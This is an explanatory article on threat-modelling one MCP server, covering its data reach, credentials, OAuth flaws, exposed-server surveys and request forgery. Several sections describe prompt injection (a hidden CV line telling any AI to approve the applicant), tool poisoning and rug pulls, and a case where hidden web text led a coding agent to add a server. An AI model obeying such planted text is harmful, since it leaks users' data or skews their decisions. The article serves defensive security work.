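# How to threat-model a single MCP server: the data it can reach, the actions it can take and how it could be misused

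## What an MCP server is and what a threat model of one must answer

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an AI application through this protocol. One server might let an assistant search a Slack workspace, another might let it read files in Google Drive, and a third might let it query a company database. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the kits that developers use to build MCP software have passed 400 million.

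A threat model of an MCP server is a short written analysis of what could go wrong once an AI model can use the server. An assistant that only writes text can mislead its reader, but one connected to a server may also be able to send messages, share files or delete records. The Model Context Protocol specification attributes the protocol's power to "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and requires users' explicit consent to all of it. Users can only consent to what they understand, and a threat model is a way to work out what they would be agreeing to before they connect the server.

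### One request, from the user to the back end and back

Suppose a recruiter keeps job applications in a cloud drive and asks an AI assistant which applicants in the March folder have warehouse experience. The recruiter works in the host, the AI application that runs the model and connects to servers; Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code are examples. For each server the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages with that server only. Behind the server lies the back end, in this case the drive. Pieced together from the Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview, the request takes this route:

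1. Before the recruiter types anything, the client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the list with the tools of every other connected server and makes the result available to the model.
2. The recruiter types the question, and the host sends it to the model.
3. The model generates a tool call: the name of a search tool and the arguments for it, such as the name of the folder.
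4. The host intercepts the call, applies whatever checks it has, and routes it to the right client, which sends it to the server.
5. The server turns the call into a request to the drive and attaches its credential, the token, key or password with which it acts there.
6. The drive checks the credential and returns the files. The server packs their text into a result and sends it to the client.
7. The host adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes an answer or generates another tool call, and the loop repeats.

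*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that the model never connects directly to a data source. Everything passes through the host, so the host is the natural place to stop a bad call. But the protocol leaves that check largely to the host's developer. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a page of the specification, recommends that a person always be able to see a tool call's inputs before it runs and deny the call. Because this is only a recommendation, a threat model has to record what the host in use actually does.

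At step 6, the drive can check little besides the credential, so it carries out any operation the credential allows. An ordinary request doesn't show whether the recruiter wanted it, the model misread the question, or a sentence in some file triggered it.

Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and one server cannot see into another. But a server receives whatever the model writes into the arguments of a tool call, which can include private text from earlier in the conversation.

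### Tools, resources and prompts

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of server features distinguishes the tools, resources and prompts a server can offer by who controls them. Tools are functions that the model can call. Resources are data, such as a file's contents, that the host application attaches to the conversation. Prompts are templates that the user picks, often from a menu. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that holds the database's schema, and a prompt with worked examples of queries.

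Tools will take up most of a threat model, because the language model can call them without the user choosing them. Resources and tool descriptions also matter, because their text reaches the model, and the server's author writes the descriptions. A server may also publish annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also allows the tool list to change over time and vary with the caller's permissions, so an analyst should take the list from the live server, using the same credential as the deployment.

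### Local and remote servers

The host starts a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages through the subprocess's standard input and output, a method called "stdio". A remote server runs independently, receives each message as an HTTP request to a single web address, and typically serves many clients. For example, the filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches is local, while the official server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, is remote and runs on Sentry's platform.

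A local MCP server runs on the user's machine but can still send data elsewhere. A local Slack server, for example, sends its requests to Slack over the internet. A server started as a subprocess ordinarily has the permissions of the user who started it, so unless someone confines it, it can open that user's other files, even if its tools don't need them. A remote server has no such access to the user's disk, but its operator handles the arguments and results of every tool call. Gaire and colleagues cite earlier work warning that people confuse local programs with remote servers and so misjudge what each can access.

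Some servers run on the user's machine but listen over HTTP. A website open in the user's browser may be able to reach such a server through DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a local address as part of the attacker's site. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check the origin of each incoming request, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

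### What the July 2026 revision changed

Much of the published work on MCP security, including the survey by Gaire and colleagues, describes a protocol that has since changed. Until July 2026, a client had to open with a handshake in which both sides declared their versions and features. A remote server could then issue a session identifier for the client to include in later requests. This design suited one application and one local program. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that, at scale, the session tied a client to the copy of the server that had issued it, so operators who ran many copies needed special routing or a shared session store.

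The revision dated 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and protocol-level sessions. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can first send a separate discovery request for the server's features, but this is optional.

Some servers still have to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket or an open database transaction. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post recommends using explicit handles for this. One tool returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. This puts the identifier in the conversation, where other text can influence how the model uses it. The specification therefore treats a handle as a name and advises servers to check the caller's authorization on every call. On a server without authentication, anyone who has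 the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

Servers can also no longer start their own requests. A server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail during a call now returns a result marked as needing input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists three features as deprecated: sampling, which lets a server have the host's model generate text for it; roots, which let the host tell a server which folders are relevant; and the protocol's own logging. All three will keep working for at least twelve months. According to Jaiswal, sampling had to go because it complicated trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. Until the old features disappear, a threat model should note which revision the host and the server each support, and cover sampling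 if both still have it.

A few of the changes help defenders directly. Remote requests now carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway between client and server can allow or block a call without parsing its body. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post describes standard tracing labels that let an operator follow one tool call from the host through the server to the systems behind it. The revision also tightened authorization, but none of these changes affects what happens when the model reads a hostile document.

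### Prompt injection

One of the recruiter's applicants has added a line of white text at the foot of a CV, telling any AI that reads it to approve the candidate for interview. The drive releases the file properly, the server reads it correctly, and the CV's text enters the conversation beside the recruiter's question. If the model recommends the applicant because of the hidden line, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in content the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The applicant can do this by submitting a CV, without access to the assistant. The example is adapted from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

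SQL injection is an older, similar problem, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. The fix is a parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the recruiter's question, the tool descriptions and the CV all reach it as a single sequence of word fragments, called tokens, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking some passages as data, training the model to give instructions priority, or scanning for suspicious text. But the marks are also tokens, and training doesn't create a boundary that the software enforces. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly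 as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and advises caution about products that promise to stop it.

He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. On this view, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the tools could. The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw, in which a malicious client obtains authorization codes through an MCP proxy server without the user's proper consent.

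A threat model should therefore assume that anyone who can write text the model reads may be able to choose the next tool call. If the server can only read files, the dishonest applicant gains at most an undeserved interview. If it also has a tool that shares files with outside addresses, a similar line could get the other applicants' CVs sent to a stranger, because private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out are now all present. An attacker who controls the server can instead put the text in a tool's description, a variant known as tool poisoning.

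Harm can also occur without an attacker. Gaire and colleagues give the example of a model that hallucinates about a tool's parameters and writes sensitive data to a public log as a result. A model that misreads "clear out the old applications" can delete the same files as one that follows a planted instruction. A credential without delete permission prevents the deletion in either case.

### The four questions and the finished document

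Threat modelling long predates MCP. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as the analysis of a representation of a system, such as a diagram, to bring out concerns about security and privacy. Most current approaches follow four questions whose wording the security consultant Adam Shostack honed between 2006 and 2014. Applied to one MCP server, they give the steps of the method:

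| Question | Step | What goes on the page |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | Map the server; list the data it can reach and the actions it can take | A diagram, a data list and an action list |
| What can go wrong? | Combine the two lists into misuse cases | Short paths from a cause, through named tools and data, to a harm |
| What are we going to do about it? | Rank the cases, choose restrictions, decide whether to connect | The ranking and the decision, with reasons |
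| Did we do a good job? | Check the worst cases against the real deployment; review after changes | What the team tested, and what would reopen the decision |

In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends "working on" over "building" in the first question, because "building" can lead a team to analyse everything that already exists. Most teams that connect an MCP server did not build it. They are working on a deployment, which is a particular server in a particular host with a particular credential. The same server with a read-only credential needs a different threat model. The third question also avoids the word "fix", because a team may instead accept a risk, transfer it, or drop the feature that creates it.

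The sources differ slightly on the last question. The Manifesto's version is "Did we do a good enough job?", which Shostack considers useful for beginners but likely to draw attention away from long-term improvement. For a single server, "good enough" means in practice that the person who approves the connection should be able to see from the document the worst thing that could plausibly happen and why the team is willing to accept it.

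The threat model should therefore be only a few pages long, with the diagram, the two lists, the ranked misuse cases and a decision to connect the server as it is, connect it with restrictions, or leave it out. Servers change often, and a longer document is harder to keep current.

### Why analyse one server at a time

People usually add servers one by one, and each server has its own operator, credential and tools. This makes it convenient to decide about each server separately, since someone can narrow its credential, switch off one of its tools or refuse to connect it without redesigning the rest. Modeling one server at a time also fits the Threat Modeling Manifesto's advice to keep each round of analysis to a manageable part of the system. Shostack adds that as analysts examine larger systems, the team can act on a smaller share of their findings.

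Analysing a server in isolation misses threats that involve other servers. The host pools the tools of all its servers for one model, so a document that arrives through the drive server can trigger a tool on the chat server. The analysis can still focus on one server if its diagram also shows the neighbouring servers and marks which ones bring in outside text and which can send data out.

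## Mapping who runs the server, what it trusts and who might attack it

The threat model starts with a diagram, which can be a whiteboard sketch. It needs a box for every party that can read or change data between the user and the back end. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into five components: the host with its client, the language model, the MCP server, the data stores behind it, and the authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. A threat model of one server should also have boxes for the user and for outside authors, the people who can put text into the back end but have no access to the assistant. For the recruiter's cloud drive, the outside authors are the job applicants.

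### Drawing the diagram

1. Draw the boxes and write under each one who operates it.
2. Draw an arrow for every flow of data or requests, and label it with what passes. Include occasional flows such as installation, sign-in and updates.
3. Mark a trust boundary on every arrow whose two ends answer to different people, and on every arrow that brings in text someone else wrote.
4. At each boundary, write down what software checks there. If there is no check, write "nothing".

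For the recruiter's drive server, the arrows and the questions to ask at each boundary might look like this:

| Arrow | What passes | Question at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| User to host | Questions and approvals | Does the approval dialog show the whole tool call? |
| Server to host and model | Tool descriptions and results | Does the host inspect descriptions, or flag a change in them? |
| Model to host and server | Tool calls with their arguments | Which calls does the host block or hold for approval? |
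| Host to authorization server | Sign-in details and codes | How does the host verify that this is the right service? |
| Server to drive | Requests with a credential | Whose permissions does the credential have? |
| Applicants to drive | CVs and cover letters | Who can submit a file, and does anyone screen its text? |
| Publisher to server | Code and updates | Who approves a new version? |

A boundary can easily go unguarded when each side relies on the other to guard it. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Mohiuddin describes two ways this happens. The host relies on the server to keep each tool's effects within proper limits, while the server relies on the host to send only vetted arguments. Mohiuddin writes that both assumptions often fail in practice, so someone needs to check what the other side does before the threat model relies on it.

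### The sign-in arrows and the Python SDK flaw

Remote servers with private data need to identify their callers. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into stages. The client contacts the server without a token, and the server directs it to the authorization server. The client registers there or presents an existing identity, then opens the user's browser. After the user signs in and approves access, the authorization server sends a short-lived code to the client's return address, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.

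A safeguard called PKCE protects that exchange. The client generates a one-time secret and at first sends only a value derived from it. It reveals the secret when it redeems the code, so an attacker who intercepts only the code can't use it.

There is often a second sign-in, because the MCP server needs a token for the back end. The user approves this access at the back end's authorization server. In the flow described in the Model Context Protocol security guidance, the MCP server exchanges the resulting code for the back end's token, then issues its own code to the client. The diagram should show both sign-ins, because a mistake in one can expose the other.

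In September 2026 the maintainers of the official Python SDK, a kit for building MCP clients and servers, disclosed a flaw at the start of this process. As The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains, the client got the location of the login service from the MCP server and did not always check it. A hostile server could direct the client to an attacker's login service, or supply details that named the user's real login service but sent the credentials elsewhere.

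The client then sent the attacker its authorization code, its one-time PKCE secret and its client secret, a long-lived password that identifies the application. The attacker could use these to get a token from the real service with whatever permissions the application had. PKCE gave no protection because the client sent the PKCE secret along with the code.

According to Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, people who had to sign in were approving the genuine page. Two of the SDK's sign-in components serve programs that run unattended, so the attack on those required no action by a person. The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for those two components and 6.5 for the interactive one. It did not affect servers built with the SDK, clients of local servers, or clients that attach their own tokens.

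Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but the two unattended components remain vulnerable until the developer also names the expected login service in a setting. The Hacker News adds that teams should clear stored client registrations after upgrading. If the client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should also replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens. The security researcher Billieres described what appears to be the same weakness in an undated post, written after 19 February 2026 and before any patch existed.

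On a diagram, the flaw appears on the arrow from the host to the authorization server, whose address came from the MCP server. It helps to label each arrow with the source of its address, since whoever supplies the address can redirect the traffic.

### Three deployments

The same server code can put quite different people in a position to do harm, depending on where it runs.

| | Local process | Self-hosted remote server | Vendor-hosted remote server |
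|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the traffic | Programs running under the user's account, and the back end's operator | The organisation's administrators, possibly its cloud provider, and the back end's operator | The vendor, and the back end's operator if that is another company |
| Who holds the credentials | The user, often in a settings file or environment variable | The organisation, often for many users in one place | The vendor, at least while it handles a request |
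| Who can change the code | The publisher, through updates, and anyone who can edit the launch settings | The organisation's developers, and the publishers of packages they use | The vendor, at any time and without the user installing anything |

Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that developers mostly distribute local servers as packages that a short command downloads and starts. Such a server has the user's own permissions, so its publisher matters more than its network address, and it also matters whether the launch command fixes a version or fetches the latest one.

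A team that hosts its own server controls the code but also has to set up the login. Popular hosting platforms such as Vercel and Railway give each deployment a public address and, as Padilla points out, don't require any authentication themselves. A server deployed there for a short test may therefore be open to anyone on the internet.

If the vendor hosting the server also runs the back end, it already has the data, so the server adds another way to reach that data without exposing it to another company. But an unrelated company hosting a connector to the recruiter's drive would see every CV the connector fetches and would hold a token for the drive while fetching them.

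Some servers fall between these types. For example, a server that listens over HTTP on the user's own machine may be open to DNS rebinding. GitHub's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python SDK does not enable DNS rebinding protection* (2025) warned that the SDK left the protection off by default for such servers. If the server also had no authentication, a malicious website could call its tools on the user's behalf.

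### Who might attack, and what each attacker needs

An outsider who can only write content needs a place to put text that the server will later fetch, such as a job application form, an email inbox or a shared folder. The attack works only if the model then reads the text and follows the instructions in it. Requiring a login doesn't stop this attacker, because the tool calls come from the recruiter's own authorized session.

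A hostile publisher has to get someone to install the server, while an attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account needs only an update that users accept. Registries may not catch either attack. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted the firm's malicious test package. If the malicious server runs locally, the attack is essentially complete once the user starts it, because it can then execute any code, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes.

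A publisher whose server runs elsewhere can still use tool poisoning, either in a tool's description or in the definitions of its parameters. The description of the recruiter's search tool might also contain an instruction for the model to read an unrelated private file and include its contents in the search request. Such a description can influence calls to other servers' tools too. The publisher could also wait until the user has approved an innocent description and then change it, which is known as a "rug pull".

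Huang and colleagues, who rate tool poisoning as critical, tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients. Six of the clients used the same model, but results still differed from client to client, so the choice of host matters. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content, and the protocol doesn't require them to. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline showed a call's arguments before it ran, but users had to scroll sideways to see long ones in full, which someone who has already approved twenty calls that day is unlikely to do.

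An unauthenticated network caller needs the address of a server that answers without a credential. This attacker calls the tools directly, with no host or model in between, so approval dialogs and the model's training against prompt injection don't stop it.

Another tenant, meaning another customer or user of the same server, has a valid login but needs a fault in how the server separates users to attack the others. *PYSEC-2026-3482*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes one such fault in the Python SDK. The SDK looked up sessions by identifier without checking that the caller's login matched the one that had opened the session, so someone logged in as a different client could inject messages into it. Servers that keep no sessions were not affected, which is one benefit of the July 2026 revision.

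An insider may not need a software fault to misuse the server. Administrators of a self-hosted server may be able to read its logs and copy its credentials. An ordinary employee can also gain access beyond their own permissions if the server uses one powerful credential for everyone. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of MCP threats (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), describes a shared server that handles a low-privilege client's request with the server's own accumulated permissions. The paper also warns that MCP has no built-in audit trail. The tracing labels in the July revision help only if the operator records them, and the back end's log may show only that the server acted.

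### How many remote servers are open

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth. To find the servers, they searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, and sent an MCP handshake to each of the 28,715 candidate addresses. They counted the addresses that responded as live servers, and a manual check of 100 of these found one false positive.

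An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. On 114 of them, anyone could anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker who did this and persuaded a user to click a sign-in link could receive the user's authorization code. On 81 servers, the client could skip or weaken PKCE. The sample probably underrepresents better-protected servers, because the team kept only servers that let clients register automatically and dropped 316 because strict corporate access controls prevented testing.

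Padilla, working alone, drew on eleven sources, including certificate logs and package registries. Over four scans in July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so 91.8% is not the share of servers that are open, although the paper treats it that way in places. Only one scan counted servers whose tools needed no credential, and there were 106 out of 464 (about 23%). Padilla also tested only servers he could reach without logging in, which raises the share without OAuth.

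Across the confirmed servers, the paper counts 687 tools that appear, from their names and descriptions, to run operating-system commands without authentication. It also reports that 41.6% of the servers in the third scan were gone three days later, so a list of exposed servers soon goes out of date.

The newest figure comes from a blog post, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers lack authentication. The post relies on data from a server directory and is weaker evidence than the two studies. The three estimates of open servers, from 23% to 53%, describe different populations, and none covers servers inside private networks. They show that a missing login is common enough to check for. A tester can do this in minutes by requesting the tool list and trying a harmless tool from outside the organisation's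 network without a credential.

### The dispute over launch commands

To start a local server, the host runs a command from its settings. In April 2026 OX Security called this a critical design flaw in MCP's official SDKs, which run whatever command the settings contain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, the command runs even if it fails to start an MCP server. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms, listed ten vulnerabilities in products that use the SDKs, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

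Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply to the researchers: "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic reasoned that the user has to approve the change to the settings file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. The MCP project likewise states in its policy that the local connection is not a sandbox, and that anyone who wants to restrict a local server's privileges must do so themselves.

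Whether the behaviour is a vulnerability depends on who can write the command. A developer who writes a fixed command into a program gains no new access, since they could have run it directly. OX Security found other products where someone else could supply the command. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its web form, but its back end also accepted local ones, so a logged-in customer could run commands on Letta's production machines. On LangFlow, another agent-building tool, an attacker could run commands without logging in.

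In the code editor Windsurf, the AI agent could edit the settings file. Hidden text from a malicious website led the agent to add a new server, and the editor ran the new server's command without asking the user.

Anthropic's answer is convincing for a user who reads and approves a command on their own machine. It doesn't fit Letta or LangFlow, where a customer or a stranger chose a command that ran on someone else's computer. The developers of those products made a mistake in allowing this, but people still dispute whether the SDK should have made that mistake harder to make. OX Security argues that tens of thousands of developers will not each discover the risk on their own. It suggested that the SDK either restrict users to a predefined list of commands or require developers to set a flag acknowledging the danger.

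A safer default seems reasonable, but a flag would only warn. A list of allowed commands has to specify the arguments as well as the program names. Flowise, another agent-building tool, allowed only certain commands, but the researchers bypassed the restriction through an argument to one of them.

The security company Cantina also places the trust boundary at the settings fields that hold the launch command. The diagram of a local server should therefore include the settings file, with an arrow from everyone who can write to it. If the agent can write to the file, then anyone whose text the agent reads can in effect write to it too.

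### STRIDE and MCP-38 as checklists

Once the diagram is complete, a checklist helps the team find threats it would otherwise overlook. STRIDE, a general-purpose checklist that predates MCP, is named for the initials of six kinds of threat. The analyst checks for each kind at every box and arrow.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for the drive server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A hostile package imitates the official drive server |
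| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An attacker slips a new instruction into a tool description |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | The drive's log shows a shared credential, not the person |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone not entitled to it | One applicant obtains the others' CVs |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Repeated searches use up the drive's request quota |
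| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A read-only user deletes files through the server's credential |

Huang and colleagues applied STRIDE to their five components and identified 57 threats. But the method only supplies questions, and an analyst who doesn't know that tool descriptions reach the model has little reason to ask about tampering with them.

MCP-38 supplies that knowledge as a list of 38 named threats. Shen and colleagues went through the protocol specification, asking what an attacker could control at each layer, and compared the candidate threats with existing security lists. They kept only threats for which they found documented evidence, from a laboratory or a real incident. The catalogue has separate entries for hostile text in tool descriptions, parameter schemas and returned content, and for descriptions that change later. It groups threats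 by the kind of fix they need and gives the STRIDE letters for each.

The evidence requirement keeps out speculation, but it also excludes attacks that nobody has yet demonstrated. STRIDE can find some of those. For example, an analyst checking the sign-in arrow for spoofing would ask whether someone could pose as the authorization server, which is the weakness behind the September SDK flaw. MCP-38 also dates from March 2026, so its entry on session hijacking partly concerns sessions that the July revision removed.

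It makes sense to go through the diagram with STRIDE first, then check MCP-38 for anything missed, crossing out entries that cannot apply, such as attacks on the standard-input channel when the server is remote. Shorter lists include the twelve categories in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). The Model Context Protocol project's security group also lists a shared view of MCP's attack surfaces among its tasks. Analysts need to add accidents themselves, because none of the 38 entries covers a model misreading a request.

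### HashiCorp's published threat model

Some vendors publish a threat model of their own server, which can save work if it covers the relevant threats. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud infrastructure from configuration files. *Security model for Terraform MCP server*, also from HashiCorp, lists five threats: hallucinations, prompt injection, tool poisoning, rug pulls, and tool shadowing, in which a compromised server overrides the tools of a trusted one.

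The page usefully covers accidents, which MCP-38 leaves out, and advises users to validate the model's output before they change any infrastructure. It also answers several questions from the deployment table for the hosted version, which is still in beta. The hosted server uses the caller's own Terraform token for one request at a time and does not store or log it. The server can do only what the token permits, and revoking the token ends its access.

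HashiCorp's page is weaker on prompt injection. It describes malicious instructions that the server executes because of poor input checking, and recommends validating the data users supply. That addresses attacks on the server's code, but not a hostile sentence in legitimate data that leads the model to make a valid tool call. HashiCorp counters tool poisoning with fixed descriptions, which works as long as nobody compromises HashiCorp's releases. The page offers no specific defence against rug pulls and advises only "precautions" against shadowing.

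The page also doesn't list the data a token can reach, the actions the tools can take, or the people who might attack. It excludes the security of infrastructure that users deploy from the model's output, although a bad infrastructure change may well be the worst thing this server could contribute to. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists almost the same five threats for a server connected to Vault, a store for passwords and keys. Because the threats hardly change between cloud infrastructure and a company's secrets, readers can't learn much from them about what either server could lose.

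HashiCorp doesn't know which host a customer uses or what permissions the customer's token has, so it could hardly have written the whole analysis. Its page helps fill in the boxes and arrows that HashiCorp controls, but the team that connects the server has to supply the rest.

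## Listing the data the server can reach

A server can usually read far more data than anyone plans to use, so a list based only on what the server is for will be too short.

### Three nested sets

Suppose a support team wants an assistant to summarise three channels of the company's chat workspace every morning. The company hosts the chat server itself and gives it one token for everybody. With invented numbers, the team might find this:

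- The task needs 3 channels.
- The server's tools can return messages from 120 channels, because the developer limited them to channels that are open to all staff.
- The token can read 400 channels, including 280 private ones to which people have added the server's account over the years.

Each set contains the one before it. The largest is the server's reach, which is everything it could read or change with its credentials, files and network position, whether or not it is meant to.

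A model that misreads a request or follows a prompt injection can still only call the server's tools, so it can reach at most the 120 open channels as long as the server's code works properly. An attacker who takes over the server or copies its token can bypass the tools and reach all 400 channels, because the limit to open channels exists only in the server's code and the chat system accepts the token for all of them. The maximum possible harm therefore depends on everything the token can reach.

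A bug can also let an ordinary tool call exceed the tools' limits. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describe such a bug in the server of Contentful, a content management service. Two tools for exporting and importing content let the model choose which network address to contact. The server attached its own access token to every request, so anyone who could influence the address could have the token sent to their own machine. A list of what the two tools normally return would not have included the token.

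Most servers may never suffer anything like this, and the ranking of misuse cases should account for that. But flaws are common enough that the inventory shouldn't assume the code is free of them. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports that researchers verified 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers.

The server may also be able to reach more data than first appears. If someone once pasted a database password into one of the 280 private channels, the database is within reach too. It is worth searching the reachable data for passwords and keys, and noting what each one opens.

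### From each credential to the data behind it

1. Find every credential. Look in the host's settings file, the server's environment variables, and any token file or secrets store that the server reads. The security company Trend Micro considers MCP configuration files a considerable risk to companies' private data. A server in the cloud may also be able to request credentials for the machine it runs on, even though nobody ever typed them into a file.
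2. Read the credential's scopes, the named permissions attached to it. The back end's administration page shows what it actually granted, which may differ from what the server's documentation recommends.
3. Find the account behind the credential. Permission to read files opens different files on an intern's account than on an administrator's. Note which groups the account belongs to and who can add it to more, because its reach can grow without any change to the server.
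4. Test what the account sees. Use the credential to query the back end directly, since the tools may hide part of the data, and count the channels, folders or tables that come back. Then try to open a few items that should be off limits. In a database, an account may see a table but only some of its rows, so the test has to cover rows as well.

The scopes may be broader than anyone intended. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client requests every scope the server lists if the server's first response doesn't specify which ones it needs. The user and the authorization server are then supposed to decide on the consent screen, because a general-purpose client can't evaluate scopes. A user in a hurry may approve the whole list.

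How long a credential lasts also matters. The German web host Mittwald supported two kinds for its MCP server. According to its setup guide, an OAuth access token expires after about an hour, while an API token for automated scripts is long-lived and has to be replaced by hand. A thief can use a copied API token until somebody revokes it. Short-lived access tokens offer less protection if the thief also gets the refresh token, which a client uses to obtain new access tokens.

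Some tools return credentials on purpose. Several tools in the MCP server from Upstash, a database provider, can return database tokens, because an agent that has just created a database usually needs to connect an application to it. If the user grants read-only access, the server removes the tokens from the results. Otherwise, the tokens enter the conversation, where an attacker could use them through prompt injection.

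### Files, caches and logs

The four steps cover the back end but miss data on the server's own machine. Environment variables are the first thing to list there, because developers often put secrets in them. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft* (2026) describes a flaw in Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots. A logged-in attacker could read any file the service could, and so obtain the API keys in its environment variables. Chainlit isn't an MCP server, but the same kind of flaw would expose any server that keeps its keys in environment variables.

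For a local server, the analyst should list the folders that the user's account can open. Syed Anas Mohiuddin warns in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) that file tools frequently expose more folders than their stated function requires. He adds that a browser-automation server may run with the user's own browser profile. The server can then reach every website where the user is logged in.

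Caches and logs can hold data that the back end has since deleted or restricted. If the support team's server keeps every tool result in full in its log for 30 days, the log is a second copy of the messages, and people who can't open the channels may be able to read it. The analyst needs to find out what the server stores, how long it keeps it, and who can read it.

### Internal network addresses and request forgery

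A server inside a company's network can often contact machines that outsiders can't. Server-side request forgery is an attack in which someone gets a server to send requests to addresses of the attacker's choosing. With an MCP server that fetches web pages, it could go like this:

1. The attacker plants text that leads the model to call the fetch tool with an internal address. If the server requires no login, the attacker can call the tool directly.
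2. The server sends the request from inside the network, behind the firewall.
3. An internal service answers, perhaps without asking for a password, because the request came from a machine it accepts.
4. The server returns the answer as a tool result.

A cloud provider's metadata service is a particularly valuable target. It answers only requests from the machine itself and can issue that machine's credentials. The security company BlueRock found that Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents to plain text with simple formatting, would fetch any address. According to The Hacker News, this could expose the machine's credentials on Amazon's cloud if the machine used the older version of the metadata service. The server could then reach everything those credentials give access to. Trend Micro warns in *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* that, in the worst case,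 an attacker who starts with an exposed MCP server can take control of the company's cloud services.

In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed request-forgery flaws in their servers. Mohiuddin had found all five:

- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking where they led. A crafted path could send its requests to internal addresses.
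- JPMorgan Chase had a documentation server with two tools that fetched content. One checked each address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address.
- Weaviate, a database company, had to restrict an endpoint setting so that it accepted only Google's own hosts.
- DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, ran a server for the national open-data platform that fetched addresses supplied by others.
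- The city government of Tangerang in Indonesia fixed a flaw of the same type.

Mohiuddin added that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings.

Google's flaw is the best documented. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) gives a publication date of 31 July and a severity of 8.0 out of 10, and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* adds that the server cleaned up the parameters users could control. The server's underlying HTTP client still followed redirects, so a tester who looked only at the parameters could have concluded that the server was safe.

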